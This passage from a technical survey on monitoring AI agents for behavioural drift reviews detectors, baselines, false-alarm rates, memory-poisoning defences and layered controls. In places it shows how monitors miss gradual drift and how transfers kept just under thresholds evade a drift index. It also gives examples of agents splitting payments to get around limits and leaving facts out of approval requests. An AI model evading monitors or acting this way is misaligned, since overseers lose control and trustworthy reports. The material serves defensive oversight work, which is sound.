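A monitor in Fernandez's simulation compared the agent's latest 30 steps with its own history. The monitor's score peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and had fallen to 0.270 by step 299, although the agent was still moving away from its approved behaviour. The history had begun to fill with drifted actions, so new ones looked less unusual.

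Comparing against a fixed baseline can still miss a small, permanent change. If the share settles three points above the baseline, the gap never reaches a five-point threshold. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule addresses this by subtracting a small allowance for noise from each week's gap and adding up the results. With an allowance of one point, three weeks at a gap of three points give 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which exceeds the threshold. Small errors in the baseline also add up and can cause false alarms, so the rule needs careful tuning.

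### Declared goals and automatic tightening

An agent may also differ from its baseline because somebody has given it a different job. *MI9*, by Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) at the bank Barclays, describes a framework that keeps a separate baseline for each goal. If an agent's tool use changes while its goal stays the same, MI9 treats the change as suspicious. If the agent declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and outside information fit the declaration.

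This removes one cause of false alarms, but it leaves less data for each baseline. An agent with 20 goals and 1,000 logged actions averages 50 actions per baseline. A declared goal is also better evidence when the user or a ticketing system has recorded it than when the agent reports it, since a drifting agent may well describe its new habit as its new goal.

MI9 treats drift as one risk factor among several, and it has four levels of response:

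| Response | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Everything, with a person checking high-risk decisions |
| Planning limits | Finish its current task, but set no new goals |
| Tool limits | Use safe or read-only versions of the restricted tools |
| Isolation | Work in a simulated environment where its actions have no outside effect |

The levels exist because stopping an agent suddenly can itself do harm. If a bank halts a trading agent after the first of two paired trades, the bank is left with the risk that the second was meant to offset.

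On 1,033 synthetic scenarios, the whole MI9 framework detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. There is no separate figure for the drift detector. Models from Google's Gemini family wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and judged the results, and the two competitors lacked the planning and memory records that MI9 uses. The reported false-positive rate of 0.0121% divides false alarms by all detections, so it does not measure how often an agent would trigger an alarm in normal use. MI9 blocked only 57.8% of the attempted violations while they were happening.

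RiskGate, which *Governing What You Cannot Observe* introduced in April 2026, has no measured results yet. The paper works through two attacks by calculation and leaves quantitative tests for later. RiskGate compares an agent's tool calls and transaction outcomes with a reference, and combines the results with other measures into an index from −1 to 1. It then fits a straight line to the last 50 values to predict when the index will reach zero:

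time left = −(current index) ÷ (slope of the line)

An index of 0.4 that falls by 0.01 at each check will reach zero after 40 checks. If the decline speeds up, it will reach zero sooner.

RiskGate's automatic controller may tighten the agent's limits or stop it, but may never loosen them, so an attacker can't train it to tolerate more and more. However, the effects of false alarms accumulate, because each one can leave the agent more restricted until a person steps in. The paper describes a loop in which strict limits cause more blocked actions, which then count as evidence for strict limits. It also presents the design as accepting false alarms to avoid misses, but the penalties it lists for adjusting the thresholds, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss, favour misses if taken at face value.

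### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a company checks 500 agents once a day, and each check of an unchanged agent has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The company can expect about

500 × 0.01 = 5

false alarms a day, or 1,825 a year. If one agent a week really does change for the worse and the monitor catches it immediately, one alarm in 36 is real. If the daily checks are independent, a perfectly stable agent has a

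1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 97%

chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Automatic suspension would interrupt almost every agent the company has.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) starts from this problem and sets the threshold according to how many false alarms the company is willing to investigate. When an agent exceeds the threshold, a person first reads a random sample of its recent reasoning and compares it with the agent's registered task. In a simulation, the method left all the unchanged agents in service and identified all the drifting ones. With a threshold calibrated on samples of the wrong size, however, the monitor flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents.

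Small samples of an agent's actions differ from its baseline by chance. In a sample of 50 actions, a stable agent will rarely use each tool in the same proportion as it does over the long run, so a threshold for detecting change that suits 5,000 actions is far too strict for 50.

A test can also hide false alarms by containing too many failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of a detector's flags were correct, but 144 of the 165 recorded runs had failed, so almost any flag would have been right. Suppose instead that 2% of runs fail, and that the detector catches 80% of failures and flags 10% of good runs. Out of 1,000 runs it flags 16 of the 20 failures and 98 of the 980 good runs, so only

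16 ÷ (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

of its flags are correct. The 2% and 80% are invented, but the paper reaches the same conclusion, that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

Thresholds may not carry over to another model either. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned alarms on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM alarm caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations on Llama 3 and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3. A different alarm caught 11 on Llama 3 and 16 on Gemma 3, but it also went off in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations, respectively. The test used conversations rather than company agents, but the result is a good reason to recalibrate a monitor whenever the agent's model changes.

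### Detectors that watch memory

A company can tolerate many false alarms if responding to each one causes little disruption, and an agent's memory allows such responses. For *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a detector that runs after an agent has retrieved its notes but before it writes a reply. It compares the people and facts in the request with those in each note, and also uses the notes' age and similarity to the request. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect notes, answer without memory or send the case for verification.

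Recall is the share of real violations that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detector's recall was 0.970 for the medical practice and 0.984 for the university registrar, with F1 scores of 0.692 and 0.573. Solving for precision gives

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1)

or about 0.54 and 0.40. These values are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs. For every 100 violations in the medical test, the detector would flag 97 and add about 83 false alarms. In the registrar test it would flag 98 and add about 145.

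This precision may be acceptable if a false alarm only removes one old note from one reply, but it would be a poor basis for suspending an agent. The true precision may also be lower, because the detector had to predict the verdicts of a judge that, according to the human check, flagged about twice as many memory-induced violations as there were.

*DriftGuard* singles out the particular memory that would change the agent's next action, using the smaller model that it trains on replays. On MPBench, a collection of memory attacks, about 4% of the retrieved memories were harmful when the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. At a setting that flags 10% of the harmless memories, the model caught 55% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 memories, that is

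23 harmful and 96 harmless memories flagged

so about four flags in five are wrong. The response makes up for this. A stronger model rewrites each flagged memory to remove the suspect instruction and keep the rest, so a false alarm costs a little detail and computing time.

In nine combinations of attack and task set, attacks succeeded 20% to 77% of the time without a defence and 3% to 6% of the time with *DriftGuard*. The agents also completed more of their ordinary tasks in all nine. The check added 1.52 seconds per task, compared with 6.19 seconds for the fastest rival. However, the tests covered only harmful memories planted by an attacker. Nobody has shown that *DriftGuard* would catch a habit of giving refunds that an agent had learnt from satisfied customers.

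Deleting or rewriting a memory is a mistake if the memory records a real change. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies a personal assistant that reads a sentence saying its user now wants short answers. The user may have changed jobs, may want short answers only in meetings, may be joking, or may never have written the sentence. The system can keep the old belief, replace it, add a new one, limit the new one to one setting, quarantine the claim or ask the user. A quarantined claim cannot affect replies, and the system deletes it after about 14 days unless other evidence supports it.

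They also prove a limit on simpler rules. If a rule considers only how old a belief is and which channel contradicted it, then

injected claims accepted + genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

where both terms are rates and δ measures how different an attacker's messages must look from real ones on those two features. If the attacker can imitate them perfectly, δ is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 100%. Asking the user escapes the limit because it brings in new information.

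| Memory rule | Successful injections | Genuine changes followed | Jokes, typos and weak hints saved as changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Keep versions, without checking the source | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Accept only what arrives from the user | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

CAPTURE generated a question in 7.8% of turns and added about 0.63 seconds to each. When an attacker adapted to it, 24.7% of injections succeeded, compared with 22.1% for the rule that accepts only the user's channel. This difference could be due to chance. Most of the test conversations were synthetic, but CAPTURE also outperformed plain version-keeping on the histories of 40 real users, by a somewhat smaller margin.

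### Who may change the baseline

A baseline becomes less useful if nobody updates it when the agent changes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tested this by making an airline service agent choose its words and actions more randomly. The old baseline became worse at separating failed runs from successful ones, and a new baseline built from the changed agent restored the detector's performance. This is a good reason to update a baseline, but updating it would also make a harmful habit look normal if the new baseline contained that habit.

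The agent should therefore not be able to write to its own baseline, and the monitor should not update that baseline automatically. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) lets users mark each alert as right or wrong. Alerts marked as wrong become new examples of acceptable requests, and the system tests the proposed baseline against the original before adopting it. This uses the knowledge of people who see the agent's work, but they may like a harmful change. For example, a sales team whose agent has started to offer generous discounts could mark every alert as wrong.

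It is safer to leave the decision to someone who does not benefit from the agent's output, and to require the agent to pass its fixed safety tests first. The company should also keep the original baseline. In the example of the research agent, a reviewer who approves a new baseline every quarter sees a movement of 13 points each time, and can see the full 52-point movement only by comparing the agent with the original baseline.

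A serious objection to monitoring agents for differences from a baseline is that it penalises learning. An agent that has found a faster way to do its job will be further from its baseline than one that has learnt nothing, and Das and colleagues found in their experiments that changed agents completed considerably more work. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* also mentions the concern that fixed baselines may not suit agents that learn.

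The objection is strong against systems that automatically restrict an agent whenever its behaviour changes, as RiskGate would. It is weaker against a monitor that prompts a review, or that measures things the company wants to keep stable. A company might let an agent's choice of search terms vary freely while it watches for new recipients, larger data exports and fewer refusals. CAPTURE offers the only direct measurement here of the trade-off between caution and learning. Compared with a method that favours recent statements, it followed 2 percentage points fewer genuine changes and reduced successful injections by 40 percentage points. The result concerns users' preferences rather than working methods, but it shows that caution need not reduce learning much.

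### Controls around the agent and the reasoning inside it

A more basic criticism is that monitors and permissions surround the agent without touching the way it reasons. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, from the research and advisory firm, sets out five failures that ordinary controls would miss:

- An agent with a limit of $1,000 per payment splits a $5,000 payment into five.
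- An agent that may read single customer records collects 200 of them into a database.
- Five agents each contact the same customer once on the same day, although the company allows one contact.
- An agent asks a manager to approve a supplier and leaves out a lawsuit and a failed quality audit.
- An agent that should find the cheapest suitable hosting service recommends one that costs 40% more because it is quicker to set up.

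The problem is worse with an agent bought from another company, because the customer may see neither its plans nor its instructions.

An outside program that keeps a history can guard against the first three failures. It can allow one payment per invoice, count the records an agent reads in a day, and keep a contact counter that all five agents share. Forrester describes a commercial system that does the first of these. In the supplier case, a program can fill in the approval form from the company's own records, so that the agent cannot omit the lawsuit. A program can also compare hosting prices if the user has stated the goal in a form it can check. But each of these rules works only if somebody has foreseen the failure. Such a rule would not have detected the evidence missing from the briefs at Soto's company, because nobody had listed that evidence.

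Attempts to govern reasoning directly have their own drawbacks. According to Forrester, some vendors take planning away from the agent, which removes much of the reason for buying it. Others inspect the plan before the agent acts, which helps only if the agent follows it. Forrester also accepts that blocking access to a tool works where the damage depends on that tool.

Other people can also check outside limits. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a signed record of each decision to allow or refuse an action, in which every entry depends on the ones before it. A customer can export the record and verify it without using the vendor's systems. Someone with access to both the database and the signing system could still rewrite the record, but anyone holding an earlier export could detect the change. A company has no comparable way to confirm that a model's stated reasons produced its action.

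### What a company can put in place now

A company does not have to wait for a reliable drift detector. It can combine five controls, each of which applies to networks, shared data and communication channels:

| Control | Network access | Shared data | Communication channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | List of permitted hosts | Only what both agent and user may read | List of permitted recipients |
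| Path-aware rules | No new host after reading restricted data | Daily cap on records read | No outside email after reading restricted data |
| Versioned memory and tools | Saved copies of every tool that opens connections | Memory that staff can restore to a tested copy | Saved text in place of links to outside instructions |
| Reassessment on change | Test a new tool before it goes online | Rerun safety tests after changes to memory | Test the agent with people outside its usual contacts |
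| Fast revocation | Close the gateway to the agent | Refuse its next read | Hold its unsent messages |

Hard limits have the strongest support because they work regardless of what the agent has learnt, as long as every action goes through the check. But they block some useful work, and people have to spend time keeping the lists up to date.

Experiments give good support for using path-aware rules against planted instructions. In the tests of FIDES, label checks stopped all the attacks but also prevented a good deal of ordinary work. Simpler rules may prevent less of it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bank transfer that must receive a manager's approval within 60 seconds, and they usually keep such rules to fewer than ten events so that people can audit them. In one of the calculated attacks on RiskGate, an agent makes a series of transfers just small enough to avoid attention.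 The drift index stays healthy throughout, so a company that relied on it alone would miss the fraud, but a separate rule about sequences blocks the last transfer.

Keeping old versions of an agent's memory makes it possible to repair the memory, but does not prevent bad entries. The version-keeping system in the CAPTURE experiments let through 34.8% of injected claims. Restoring an old version also removes anything useful the agent has learnt since, and does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. Versions should cover the descriptions of tools as well as their code, because a new description can change which tool the model picks even when the code stays the same, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out.

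The main evidence for reassessing agents comes from experiments in which harmless work weakened an agent's refusals. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a free tool, AgentTrust, that generates test requests from an agent's declared abilities. A weather agent that covers only current conditions, for example, receives ordinary questions, unrelated ones and near misses, such as how much snow Boston had last winter. AgentTrust then compares the reply with a log of what the agent did, so it can catch an agent that refuses a request after using a tool it never declared.

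Red Hat found that violations cluster around the near misses, so a company should put most of its test requests there. But Red Hat reports no error rates, and the tool tests only single exchanges and uses a language model as judge. Every reassessment also takes test runs and staff time, so a short set of tests after each change is more realistic than a full review.

Fast revocation limits the damage once somebody has noticed a problem. A stop switch that a program checks before every action takes effect at the next action, even if the agent's token has not expired. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that such checks have drawbacks. Each action must wait for a network request, a policy decision and a write to the record. Every agent needs a small companion program to manage its identity, and if the control system fails, all the agents stop. The first agent takes several times as much code as an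 uncontrolled one, although later agents can reuse most of it. For an agent with a short, fixed list of actions and no outside contacts, Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside the agent's own program sufficient.

They also describe how one of their own verification programs checked nothing for fifty days while it reported that it was ready. Any company with a monitor should look for this fault, because a broken monitor produces the same empty list of alarms as a quiet week. To tell the two apart, a company can have a test agent attempt a harmless forbidden action every day, and treat a day without the resulting alarm as a failure of the monitor.
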